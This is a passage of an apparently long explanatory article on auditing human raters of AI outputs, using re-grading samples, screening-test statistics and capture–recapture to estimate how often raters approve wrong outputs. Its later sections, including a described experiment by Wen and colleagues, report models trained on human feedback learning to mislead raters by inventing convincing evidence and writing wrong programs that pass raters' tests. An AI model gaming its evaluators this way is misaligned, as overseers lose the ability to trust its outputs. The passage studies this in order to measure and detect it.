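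They also give a reassuring example from a real study of heart scans, in which doctors found 32 missed cases and the corrected sensitivity was 65%. Finding 25 would have raised it to 68%, and finding 40 would have lowered it to 62%. A sample that contains a few dozen wrongly rejected outputs should therefore give a fairly stable false-negative rate.

### When the sample contains no correct output

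Suppose experts re-grade 90 random rejections and all of them are wrong. The estimated false-negative rate is zero, and so is its standard error, because r × (1 − r) is zero when r, the share of re-graded rejections that are wrong, is 1. Reporting "0%, plus or minus 0" would be badly misleading. Webber notes that small samples often create a false impression of perfect recall, and that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small because it is then less likely to contain a missed document.

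Tang and colleagues deal with this case by asking how many correct rejections there could have been without any turning up in the sample. If K of the 450 rejections were correct, the probability that a random 90 would include none of them is

(360/450) × (359/449) × (358/448) × …, with K factors.

With K = 16 this probability is 2.6%, and with K = 17 it is 2.1%. The upper limit is the largest K for which it is at least 2.5%, so the auditor should report that between 0 and 16 of the rejected outputs were correct. If 400 of the approved outputs were correct and 150 were wrong, as before, the false-negative rate is between 0% and 16/416, or 3.8%. The false-positive rate is between 150/600 and 150/584, or 25.0% to 25.7%.

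If experts had re-graded only nine rejections and found them all wrong, as many as 149 of the rejected outputs could still have been correct. The false-negative rate could then be as high as 27% and the false-positive rate as high as 33%. Both samples give an estimate of zero for the false-negative rate, so readers can tell only from the upper limit that the smaller sample is nearly worthless.

Samples with one or two correct outputs also need care. Webber compared nine kinds of interval on simulated legal searches in which few of the documents left out by the search were relevant. The standard normal-approximation interval, calculated directly on the recall scale, contained the true recall 86% of the time instead of 95%. In a real evaluation from 2009, it ran from 48.5% to 107.0%. Webber recommends a Bayesian interval, which reached 95% in the simulations and ran from 45.1% to 92.8% in the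 2009 case. This method starts with a weak prior for the number of relevant documents in each group and updates it with the sample. It then draws 40,000 plausible pairs of totals, calculates the recall for each pair, and reports the range that contains the middle 95%. Auditors of model outputs could use the same method, counting correct outputs instead of relevant documents.

### Using a score to choose rejections

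Random sampling treats all rejections alike, although the auditor may have a good idea of where the correct ones are. Stratified sampling uses this information to divide the rejections into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a group needs few labels if almost everything or almost nothing in it violates the rules, and that a poor classifier makes the groups less useful but cannot bias the estimate, since people still make the final judgement.

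The standard rule is Neyman allocation, which, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, assigns re-grades to each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. In the earlier example with raters' confidence, 70 of the 150 outputs rejected unsurely were correct, compared with 30 of the 300 rejected confidently. The standard deviations are about 0.5 and 0.3, so the products are about 75 and 90. Of 90 re-grades, 41 should therefore go to the unsure group and 49 to the confident one. This lowers the standard error of the false-negative rate from 2.8 points under a simple random sample to 2.5. Sampling the groups in proportion to their size, 30 and 60, lowers it to 2.6. The earlier auditor's choice of 60 unsure rejections and 30 confident ones gained almost nothing over a simple random sample.

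In practice nobody knows the standard deviations beforehand, so Tang and colleagues propose an optional second phase. Clinicians first read a random pilot sample, and the researchers use it to estimate how much the missed cases vary between five groups of predicted risk. If Neyman allocation is expected to reduce the variance enough (they required the variance under simple random sampling to be at least 1.1 times the variance under Neyman allocation), they use it for the remaining charts. Otherwise they continue with simple random sampling.

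The two-phase design brought only small gains. In simulations where the risk score strongly predicted the missed cases, it reduced the typical error and the width of the intervals by about 4%. Where the score was uninformative, the design made no difference. In the breast cancer data, the design reduced the error in sensitivity at four years from 11.1 to 10.8 points but slightly increased the error at three and five years. Even perfect knowledge of the missed cases would have helped only modestly, since the variance under simple random sampling was 1.08, 1.19 and 1.24 times that under ideal allocation at the three endpoints.

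Tang and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling for Efficient Chart Validation* (Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang, 2026), that random sampling of charts often did about as well as Neyman sampling. In a comparable result for language models, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used automatic scores to decide where human labels were most needed, which lowered the mean squared error on one set of human preferences by 3% in one configuration and 7% in another. For most audits, a simple random sample is probably the better choice, because it is easier to carry out correctly and its formulas are simpler.

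### Dividing a fixed budget

In the design so far, the auditor re-grades every approved output, which makes sense if that work is already done. An auditor who has not re-graded anything yet can sample the approved outputs too, and may have to if the set of outputs is large. Each re-graded approval is then weighted by one divided by the fraction of approved outputs sampled.

The best division of a fixed number of re-grades depends on which error rate matters. Let A be the number of approvals, m1 the number re-graded, and a the wrong share among them. The odds of a false positive are

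FPR / (1 − FPR) = (A × a) / (R × r).

A and R are known, so the error comes from a and r. The variance of the log odds is approximately

(c1/w1)/m1 + (c0/w0)/m0,

minus a constant for the finite population, which does not affect the best split. Here c1/w1 is the number of correct approvals for each wrong one, 400/150 or 2.67, and c0/w0 is the same ratio among rejections, 100/350 or 0.29. With a fixed total, the sum is smallest when m1 and m0 are in proportion to the square roots of these two ratios:

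m1/m0 = √[(c1/w1) / (c0/w0)] = √9.33 = 3.1.

To measure the false-positive rate, the auditor should re-grade about three approvals for each rejection. Wrong outputs are a minority of the approvals, so it takes many re-grades to estimate their number accurately, whereas most rejected outputs are wrong, so a small sample is enough. To measure the false-negative rate, the auditor should instead re-grade about three rejections for each approval.

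The 9.33 under the square root is the odds ratio from the second section. Selective re-grading leaves it unchanged, so an auditor can estimate it from the raw counts of an earlier audit, as long as that audit chose outputs at random within each verdict group. A rough estimate is enough, because with 200 re-grades in the running example, a split of 2 to 1 or 5 to 1 would increase the standard error of the false-positive rate by only about 3% compared with the best split.

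The rule agrees with a calculation by Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994) in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, which looked for the most efficient way to estimate a test's sensitivity. For a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, they found that 6.2% of the verified people should be test-positive. The rule gives the same figure, because the test's odds ratio is 231, the square root of 231 is 15.2, and one positive for every 15.2 negatives is 6.2%. If 1% of people have the disease, verifying equal fractions of test-positives and test-negatives would make only 1.7% of the verified people test-positive. Raising that share to 6.2% reduced the total number of verifications by about 11%. The reduction was about 50% for a test with a sensitivity of 30%, but almost zero for sensitivities above 80%.

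In the running example, the gain from a better split is much larger. These standard errors refer to the 1,000 outputs themselves:

| Approvals re-graded | Rejections re-graded | Total | Standard error, false-positive rate | Standard error, false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 90 | 640 | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 483 | 157 | 640 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 190 | 450 | 640 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
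| 150 | 50 | 200 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |

Re-grading 100 outputs from each group measures the false-negative rate as precisely as re-grading all 550 approvals and 90 rejections, with less than a third of the work. The smaller audit measures the false-positive rate less precisely, but a standard error of about three points may still be small enough to show whether raters approve 30% or 50% of wrong outputs.

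The number of re-grades needed hardly grows with the number of outputs. If the model had produced 100,000 outputs in the same proportions, re-grading 150 approvals and 50 rejections would still give a standard error of 3.2 points for the false-positive rate.

Re-grading only a sample of the approvals makes the wrong share among them an estimate, with a standard error of 4.0 points for 100 re-graded approvals. Webber notes the same conflict in document searches. Giving 20% of the reviews to the documents found and 80% to the rest came close to the narrowest interval for recall in a range of cases, but it made precision, the share of found documents that are relevant, hard to measure. An auditor who needs both the wrong share and the error rates could start by splitting the re-grades evenly between approvals and rejections.

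An auditor can also re-grade in stages. Wruck, Yiannoutsos and Hughes (2006), in *A sequential design to estimate sensitivity and specificity*, first choose a sample that estimates specificity efficiently, and take a second sample for sensitivity only if the specificity is good enough. In most situations they examined, this compared well with a fixed-size design. An auditor worried about rater exploitation could follow the same order and begin by re-grading three approved outputs for each rejected one. If the raters had approved most of the wrong outputs, the auditor could replace or retrain them before measuring how many correct outputs they reject.

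### A protocol for the audit

1. Save every output with its verdict, including the rejections, and fix the list before sampling. Record anything that might later serve to divide the outputs into groups, such as task type, the rater's confidence and the reward-model score.

2. Decide which error rate matters most and how wide an interval is acceptable. Use a pilot or an earlier audit to choose the number of approvals and rejections. In a design with strata or a second phase, write down the groups, the pilot size, the total budget and the rule for switching. Tang and colleagues require all of these in advance.

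3. Draw both samples with a random number generator before any expert sees an output, and keep the seed so that others can repeat the draw. Every output must have a chance of selection above zero. If long outputs can never be chosen, the results do not apply to them.

4. Record each output's sampling probability. In the running example it is 1 for approvals and 0.2 for rejections. If other re-grades exist, for instance from users' appeals, keep them out of the random sample. An appealed output can enter the sample only if the generator happens to pick it.

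5. Shuffle approvals and rejections together and remove the first verdict, the rater's comments and the reward score. With 550 approvals and 90 rejections, an expert who guessed "approved" every time would be right 86% of the time, so a more even split also hides the verdict better. Give experts the same instructions, time and sources for both groups.

6. Get a grade for every sampled output, including the long and tedious ones, and do not replace the difficult ones with others. If some grades are still missing, calculate both rates twice, counting the ungraded outputs first as all wrong and then as all correct. Suppose experts find 66 wrong and 19 correct among the 90 rejections and cannot decide on five. The false-positive rate is then between 29.7% and 31.3%, and the false-negative rate between 19.2% and 23.1%, before sampling error.

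7. Weight each re-graded output by one divided by its sampling probability and calculate both error rates with their intervals. If the sample of rejections contains no correct output, report the upper limit for the number that the sample could have missed.

8. Publish the number of outputs, re-grades, and wrong and correct grades in each verdict group, along with the sampling probabilities. State whether the intervals describe only these outputs or the raters' work in general. With these counts, a reader can recalculate every rate and check that nobody has reported the wrong share among approved outputs as the false-positive rate.

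## Comparing two groups of raters on the same outputs

An auditor cannot measure the error rates of one group of raters without a random sample of rejections, but can still compare two groups that judge the same outputs. Suppose hurried raters judge the 1,000 outputs in the running example. Assisted raters, who have more time and a tool that points out possible mistakes, then judge the same outputs. Each group gives one verdict per output, and experts re-grade every output that at least one group approved.

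| Verdicts | Wrong on re-grade | Correct on re-grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups approved | 27 | 280 | 307 |
| Only hurried raters approved | 123 | 120 | 243 |
| Only assisted raters approved | 63 | 70 | 133 |
| Both groups rejected | ? | ? | 317 |

### The unknown total cancels

Let W be the number of wrong outputs among all 1,000, which the auditor does not know. Hurried raters approved 27 + 123 = 150 of them and assisted raters approved 27 + 63 = 90, so

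FPR(hurried) = 150/W

FPR(assisted) = 90/W

FPR(assisted) / FPR(hurried) = 90/150 = 0.6.

W cancels, so assisted raters approve wrong outputs 0.6 times as often as hurried raters, however many of the 317 unexamined outputs are wrong. The total number of correct outputs cancels in the same way. Hurried raters approved 400 correct outputs and assisted raters approved 350, so the ratio of assisted to hurried sensitivity is 350/400, or 0.875.

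Comparing the two ratios helps show whether raters distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones better or have only become stricter. Raters who turned a random 40% of their approvals into rejections would have a ratio of 0.6 for both wrong and correct outputs. The assisted raters approved 40% fewer wrong outputs but only 12.5% fewer correct ones, so they also distinguish better between the two.

The cancellation needs both groups to face the same W, so it fails for two models, whose outputs can contain different numbers of errors.

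### Comparisons of screening tests

Schatzkin, Connor and Taylor set out this method in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1987, for comparing a new screening test with an old one when doctors cannot give everyone a biopsy. Only people who test positive on at least one of the tests need the definitive procedure. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they use McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases where the two tests disagree. In the example, hurried raters alone approved 123 wrong outputs and assisted raters alone approved 63. If the groups had the same false-positive rate, these numbers would be equal on average. The test statistic is

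(123 − 63)² / (123 + 63) = 19.4,

and chance alone would push it above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √[(123 + 63)/(150 × 90)], or 0.117, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.48 to 0.76.

Schatzkin and colleagues discuss ratios of both sensitivities and specificities, but the ratio of specificities still depends on W, the number of wrong outputs. It equals (W − 90)/(W − 150), which could be anywhere from 1.16 to 1.95 here. When a disease is rare, nearly everyone is healthy, so the equivalent of W is almost known and the problem disappears. Wrong outputs seldom make up such a large share of the total.

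When two tests are compared, one often finds more disease but also raises more false alarms. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests when individuals negative on both tests are not verified*, measure this trade-off as the ratio of extra false positives to extra true positives. Hurried raters approve 60 more wrong outputs and 50 more correct ones than assisted raters, a ratio of 1.2. A developer could use this ratio to decide whether the assistance is worthwhile. But Chock and colleagues warn that the ratio depends on how common the disease is and applies only to the population studied. If the same raters judged the better model from the opening example, with 800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones, hurried raters would approve 24 more wrong outputs and 80 more correct ones than assisted raters, a ratio of only 0.3.

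Prostate screening provides a real example. In *Racial differences in operating characteristics of prostate cancer screening tests*, Smith, Bullock and Catalona (1997) compared the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) with a rectal examination in 18,527 white and 949 black men. They recommended a biopsy if either result was suspicious.

| Men who tested positive | Cancer found, PSA | Cancer found, rectal examination |
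|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 22% |
| Black | 48% | 38% |

PSA detected more cancers than the rectal examination in both groups. It also gave fewer false positives among white men but more among black men, although the difference among black men was not statistically significant. Based on the percentages in the table, the odds of cancer for white men were 34 to 66 after a positive PSA test and 22 to 78 after a positive rectal examination. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 1.8, which is PSA's relative sensitivity divided by its relative false-positive rate. The same calculation gives 1.5 for black men. Both figures assume that the men who skipped the recommended biopsy were similar to those who had it.

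Pepe and Alonzo (2001) developed a regression framework for such ratios, which lets an analyst test whether a ratio differs between groups. An auditor could use it to check whether assistance reduces false approvals more for code than for factual questions. In *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests for detecting presence of disease*, Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe (2002) adapted the planning formulas to studies that can verify only positives, and applied them to a comparison of two smear tests for cervical cancer.

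The method also covers rules that combine two verdicts. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* compares a lenient rule, which calls a patient positive if either of two scans is positive, with a strict rule that requires both. In its invented data on lung cancer, the lenient rule finds 2.5 times as many cancers (35 against 14) and raises 6.5 times as many false alarms (26 against 4). A developer could similarly estimate the effect of requiring approval from both groups of raters. That rule would let through 27 wrong outputs, compared with 150 for the hurried raters alone, and keep 280 of 400 correct ones.

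### Giving each group different outputs

Sometimes one person cannot take both tests, as with the two smear tests for cervical cancer discussed in *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests When Complete Disease Verification Is Not Feasible* (Alonzo and Kittelson, 2006). Researchers can instead assign each person to one test at random, which makes the share with the disease equal on average across the two groups. A developer could likewise divide one model's outputs at random between hurried and assisted raters, and compare wrong approvals per output received.

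Dropouts can make randomised groups less comparable. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests in nonblinded randomized paired screen-positive trials* (Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) describes a cervical screening trial in which women either took their own sample or had a clinician take it. More women withdrew from the clinician group, and those who withdrew may well have been at higher risk. Hurried raters who skip long or difficult outputs would create the same problem.

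In that trial, women who tested positive on their first test also took the other one, and van de Ven and colleagues use these second results to avoid the bias. To apply this to raters, each group would judge the outputs that the other had approved. Assisted raters would approve 27 of every 150 wrong outputs that hurried raters had approved, or 18%. Hurried raters would approve 27 of every 90 that assisted raters had approved, or 30%. Dividing 18% by 30% gives 0.6 again, and neither percentage depends on how many wrong outputs each group received. The calculation assumes that the order of the two judgements makes no difference, so the second group should not know the first verdict.

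### What the ratio leaves open

A ratio of 0.6 is compatible with false-positive rates of 30% and 18%, but also with 70% and 42%. Experts found 213 wrong outputs, and the 317 that both groups rejected could add anywhere from none to 317 more. W is therefore between 213 and 530, which gives these limits:

| | Lowest | Highest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, hurried raters | 28.3% | 70.4% | 30% |
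| False-positive rate, assisted raters | 17.0% | 42.3% | 18% |
| Difference between them | 11.3 points | 28.2 points | 12 points |

The range for the hurried raters is narrower than the 25% to 100% that their approvals alone would allow, because experts also graded 133 outputs that the hurried raters had rejected but the assisted raters had approved. The auditor should not extrapolate from those 133 to all 450 rejections, because the assisted raters picked out the ones that looked correct.

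The ratio of the false-negative rates is also unknown. Assisted raters certainly rejected 50 more correct outputs than hurried raters, but the counts could be 120 and 70 or 437 and 387. The true counts are 150 and 100.

### Capture–recapture

Turning the ratio into two separate rates requires an estimate of W. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of all the fish.

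Here a group "catches" a wrong output by approving it. Of the 90 wrong outputs that assisted raters approved, hurried raters had also approved 27, or 30%. If those 90 are typical of all wrong outputs, the hurried raters' false-positive rate is 30%, and the total is

W = 150 × 90 / 27 = 500.

Both figures are correct. Equivalently, the number of wrong outputs that both groups rejected is 123 × 63 / 27 = 287. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of case reporting in Wallonia, Belgium, gives this general formula for cases missing from both of two registers.

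Even when the method's assumption holds, the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 27 outputs. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which estimates how many infections two reporting systems recorded, uses a version of the method that reduces small-sample bias and gives a confidence interval. Applied to the raters, this version gives an estimate of 490 wrong outputs, with a 95% interval from 356 to 624. The total cannot exceed 530, so the hurried raters' false-positive rate would be between 28% and 42%.

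Goldberg and colleagues applied capture–recapture to a breast cancer screening programme that used several detection methods. Capture–recapture requires at least two independent ways of detecting the disease. They report that four rounds of roughly annual screening and long-term follow-up of everyone screened supported its usefulness.

### When the same errors fool both groups

Hurried and assisted raters are unlikely to be deceived independently. Independence would mean that a wrong output that deceives hurried raters is no more likely than other wrong outputs to deceive assisted raters. But some errors are obvious and others are well hidden, and a model that has learned to persuade people would produce errors that deceive both groups.

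Suppose the two groups approve 150 and 90 wrong outputs as before, but 60 of these are the same outputs. The estimate becomes

W = 150 × 90 / 60 = 225,

less than half of the true 500. The hurried raters' false-positive rate appears to be 67% instead of 30%, and the assisted raters' 40% instead of 18%. The ratio is still 0.6, because the same wrong total divides both numbers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*, found the same kind of bias in a simulation. The true sensitivities were 70% and 80%, but a model that assumed independence estimated them at 80% and 90%. Its intervals end almost exactly at 80% and 90%, probably because the prior distributions also ended there, so the bias might have been larger with wider priors.

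An auditor can sometimes detect the problem, because the number of outputs that both groups rejected is known. With an overlap of 60, the independence formula predicts that 90 × 30 / 60 = 45 of these outputs are wrong. If the groups judge correct outputs independently, it predicts that 120 × 70 / 280 = 30 are correct. The predicted total is 75, but the two groups actually rejected 350 outputs in common, so independence must be false for the wrong outputs, the correct ones or both.

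In *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, Böhning and Patilea (2008) used a simple test of independence and found that screening data often contradict the assumption that the two diagnostic tests are independent. They proposed two estimators that allow the tests to be associated, if the association takes the same form in sick and healthy people. In several studies where doctors had established everyone's diagnosis, these estimators did better than the conventional ones. In *A few remarks on “A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests”*, Chu and Nie (2008) disputed Böhning and Patilea's claim that maximum likelihood estimates are hard to obtain in such models.

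If the association has the same odds ratio for wrong and correct outputs, the 350 common rejections divide in the same proportion as the two predictions, 45 to 30, which gives 210 wrong outputs and 140 correct ones. The estimated total of wrong outputs is 180 + 210 = 390, and the hurried raters' estimated false-positive rate is 38.5%, much closer to the true 30% than the earlier 67%. But their false-negative rate is estimated at 34.4%, when it is really 20%, because the calculation assigns some of the association to correct outputs, where there was none. Persuasive errors are likely to cause this kind of imbalance between wrong and correct outputs.

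The data cannot show whether the shared-association assumption is true. The table supplies six independent numbers, and the model has six unknowns: the share of correct outputs, two error rates for each group and the strength of the association. Any such model therefore fits perfectly. In *A two stage estimation for screening studies using two diagnostic tests*, Li, Chu and Nie (2015) say that such assumptions are generally untestable for this reason. Liu and colleagues note that five models of this kind gave different estimates with the same likelihood, and conclude that analysts can use them only as a sensitivity analysis.

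Their solution is to supply outside information about the tests' sensitivity. They applied it to 5,727 people who took two stool tests for bowel cancer and large polyps. Doctors found disease in 29 of the 367 who tested positive on either test, and did not examine the other 5,360. With priors based on expert opinion and earlier papers, the estimated sensitivities were 60% and 68%. With priors that allowed any value, they were 31% and 27%, with intervals from about 1% to 97%. With optimistic priors, both were about 87%. The specificities hardly changed, since nearly all the unexamined people were healthy under any of these assumptions.

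Selecting outputs at random removes the need to assume independence, because an error's persuasiveness cannot affect whether it is drawn. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on an "anchor stream" design, in which a random sample of the population serves as one of the two lists. For model outputs, a random sample would take the place of the assisted raters' list. If experts re-grade a random 200 of the 1,000 outputs, they find about 100 wrong ones, of which hurried raters had approved about 30. The estimated total number of wrong outputs is again 150 × 100 / 30 = 500.

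An auditor who already has verdicts from two groups can re-grade even fewer outputs. A random 50 of those that both groups rejected would be enough to estimate each group's false-positive and false-negative rates. For the hurried raters, the standard error would be less than one percentage point for the false-positive rate and about two points for the false-negative rate, whether or not the groups' mistakes overlap.

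## Comparing a model before and after training on human feedback

When two groups of raters judge the same outputs, the number of wrong outputs is the same for both, so it cancels when the groups are compared. A study of rater exploitation usually has one group of raters judging two models, the original and the trained one. Training changes the number of wrong outputs, so it no longer cancels, and the figures experts get by re-grading only approved outputs can move in the wrong direction.

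### How approved-only figures can hide exploitation

Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the running example come from a model before training. After training, the model answers the same 1,000 prompts and gets 700 right. Raters still approve 80% of its correct outputs, but they now approve half of its wrong ones. In the last column, training instead made the model less accurate, and the raters' error rates stayed the same.

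| | Before training | After: more accurate, more persuasive | After: less accurate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 500 | 700 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 300 | 600 |
| Correct and approved | 400 | 560 | 320 |
| Wrong and approved | 150 | 150 | 180 |
| Approval rate | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| Wrong share among approved | 27.3% | 21.1% | 36.0% |
| Approved-and-wrong share | 15% | 15% | 18% |
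| Rater false-positive rate | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Rater false-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An auditor who re-grades only approved outputs would probably report that the more persuasive model had improved, because approvals rise, a smaller share of them are wrong, and the share of all outputs that are both approved and wrong stays the same. However, raters now approve half of the model's wrong outputs, up from 30%. For the model that only became less accurate, both shares rise, and the auditor might wrongly report that it had learned to fool its raters.

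The two cases follow from one identity:

false-positive rate = approved-and-wrong share / share of all outputs that are wrong.

The false-positive rate is the share of outputs that are approved and wrong, divided by the share that are wrong. It is 15% / 50% = 30% before training and 15% / 30% = 50% for the more persuasive model. Re-grading only approved outputs gives the numerator. If accuracy stays the same, the false-positive rate rises in proportion to the approved-and-wrong share, so the auditor can measure the relative change from that share alone. If accuracy improves, the approved-and-wrong share should fall, and if it stays level, as it does here, that is a warning sign that the false-positive rate has risen.

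Without the denominator, the assumption-free limits described earlier are too wide to show a change. The lower limit is 25% before training and 34.1% (150/440) after it, and the upper limit is 100% both times, so the rate could have fallen or risen. But if a random sample of rejections had already shown that the original rate was 30%, re-grading only the trained model's approvals would prove a rise, since the new rate cannot be below 34.1%.

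### Where the denominator can come from

An earlier expert review or a benchmark with an answer key may already show how accurate a model is. That accuracy gives the missing total of wrong outputs, which in turn gives both error rates, as explained earlier. For the trained model, an accuracy of 70% gives the error rates of 50% and 20% in the table.

This works only if the accuracy figure describes the outputs that the raters judged. It must come from the same model version, prompt mix and settings, and whoever measured it must have used the same definition of "correct" as the experts who re-grade. Even a small mismatch can distort the estimated false-positive rate. An accuracy of 80%, perhaps from a slightly easier benchmark, would give a rate of 75%, and an accuracy of 60% would give 37.5%. The re-grades provide a rough check. Experts have already found 56% of the outputs correct and 15%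 wrong, so an accuracy figure below 56% or above 85% cannot apply to this set.

An accuracy estimated from a sample also has a margin of error. If experts grade 200 separate outputs from the trained model and find 70% correct, the false-positive rate could plausibly be from 41% to 63%. If they instead re-grade a random 50 of the 290 rejections, the range narrows to about 44% to 56%, and they grade only a quarter as many outputs.

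### Easy errors disappear first

The false-positive rate can rise even if no error has become more convincing. Suppose that 300 of the original model's 500 errors were obvious and raters caught them all, while the other 200 were subtle and raters approved 150 of them. Training then removes 200 of the obvious errors and leaves the other 300 errors unchanged. The false-positive rate rises from 150/500 to 150/300, or from 30% to 50%, as in the table.

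This is why a claim of rater exploitation must be based on comparable outputs. One solution is to use only the prompts that both models got wrong. In this example there are 300 such prompts, and raters approved 150 of each model's answers to them. The approval rate is therefore 50% for both models, and the apparent exploitation disappears.

An auditor can make this comparison without sampling the rejections. For each prompt on which raters approved a wrong answer from one model, experts also grade the other model's answer, even if raters rejected it. This identifies every prompt that both models got wrong and on which raters approved at least one answer. The total number of prompts that both models got wrong is unknown, but it is the denominator of both models' false-positive rates, so it cancels from their ratio. If raters approved 90 of the original model's answers to these prompts and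 150 of the trained model's, the rate rose by two thirds. In the running example, this method requires at most 300 extra re-grades, and fewer if raters approved both answers to many prompts. It gives only the ratio of the rates, and it leaves out prompts that only one model got wrong.

### Leniency and lost discrimination

The false-negative rate helps explain a rise in the false-positive rate. Raters who become more lenient approve more outputs, both wrong and correct, so the false-negative rate falls. Raters who find it harder to tell correct outputs from wrong ones may approve more wrong outputs without approving more correct ones.

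Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate and measure these two effects. It assumes that a rater forms an impression of how correct each output looks and approves the output if that impression exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, impressions of correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres measures how well raters discriminate. A false-positive rate of 30% puts the threshold 0.52 standard deviations above the centre for wrong outputs, and a false-negative rate of 20% puts it 0.84 below the centre for correct ones, so the centres are 1.37 standard deviations apart.

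If the raters become more lenient while the two curves stay where they are, they approve half of the wrong outputs when their threshold reaches the centre of the curve for wrong outputs. The centre of the curve for correct outputs is then 1.37 standard deviations above the threshold, so the raters reject only 8.6% of correct outputs.

| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Distance between centres |
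|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Leniency alone | 50% | 8.6% | 1.37 |
| Running example after training | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |

If raters had only become more lenient, they would have rejected about 60 of the trained model's 700 correct outputs, a false-negative rate of 8.6%. They rejected 140, so they have also become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. The 8.6% depends on the assumed curves, but other reasonable assumptions give similar figures. For example, the rate is 9.7% if the odds ratio stays at 9.3.

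These figures do not show whether it was the raters or the outputs that changed. If training makes every output look more polished, correct or not, both curves move up together, which changes the error rates in the same way as lowering the threshold. An auditor can rule out a change in the raters by mixing the two models' outputs and showing them to the same people in the same period, without saying which model wrote which. Any difference in error rates beyond chance then comes from the outputs.

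### An experiment with a correct answer for every output

Wen and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with human raters, and they had a reference answer for every output. In the first of two tasks, a model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average.

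The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from human judgements on the same kind of task, and another with a general reward model built from user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. They had too few human judgements to build a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

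Thirty-five freelancers rated the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each answer and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience rated the programs, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run it. Raters did not know which model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice. They used a five-point scale to rate their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

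| Training | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Change in approval rate | Change in raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points | +15.6 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points | +7.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points | +14.4 points |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong, so removing easy errors could not raise the rate. This restriction works especially well for the reading questions, which have only two possible answers. If both models are wrong, they have chosen the same answer, so the raters' verdicts can differ only because of the arguments. The restriction works less well for programs, because two wrong programs can have quite different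 faults.

According to an appendix, Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions for each task. They drew 200 from questions that the two models had both got right or both got wrong, balancing the two kinds, and 50 from questions that only one model had got right. Both models would appear about 50% accurate on the first 200, whatever their real accuracy, so the researchers reweighted the responses to restore the original proportions when estimating accuracy, approval and overall error. For example, if both models were wrong on the same 30% of all questions, but those questions made up 40% of the sample, each such question would count as 0.75 of a question. The false-positive rate doesn't need these weights, because it uses only one kind of question.

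As in the earlier example of 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, choosing questions by correctness does not bias the error rates. Because the sample is balanced, each false-positive rate is probably based on about 100 questions. The smallest rise was 18.3 points, for programming. With one judgement per question, its standard error would be about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The published figures also show whether raters had merely become more lenient. The overall error rate is the share of outputs approved and wrong plus the share rejected and correct. The approval rate minus the accuracy is the first of these shares minus the second. If accuracy stayed the same, then

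change in approved-and-wrong share = (change in error rate + change in approval rate) / 2

change in rejected-and-correct share = (change in error rate − change in approval rate) / 2.

| Training | Approved-and-wrong share | Rejected-and-correct share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +10.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Questions, general reward | +8.4 points | −1.0 points |
| Programming | +14.4 points | about 0 |

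If raters only became more lenient, false rejections should fall noticeably. In the running example, where half of the outputs are wrong, leniency that raised the false-positive rate from 30% to 50% would raise the approved-and-wrong share by 10 percentage points and lower the rejected-and-correct share by 5.7 points. None of the three cases shows this pattern. With the task-specific reward, raters even rejected more correct answers than before, so they had clearly become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

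Carelessness does not explain the result either. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The overall error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three cases, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models using the correct answers as the reward, and accuracy improved while the false-positive rate rose much less.

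The outputs suggest how the raters were misled. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers than the original model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure, so raters relied on running their own tests. One of these programs passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the rater easily found its mistake.

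### The dispute over the training setup

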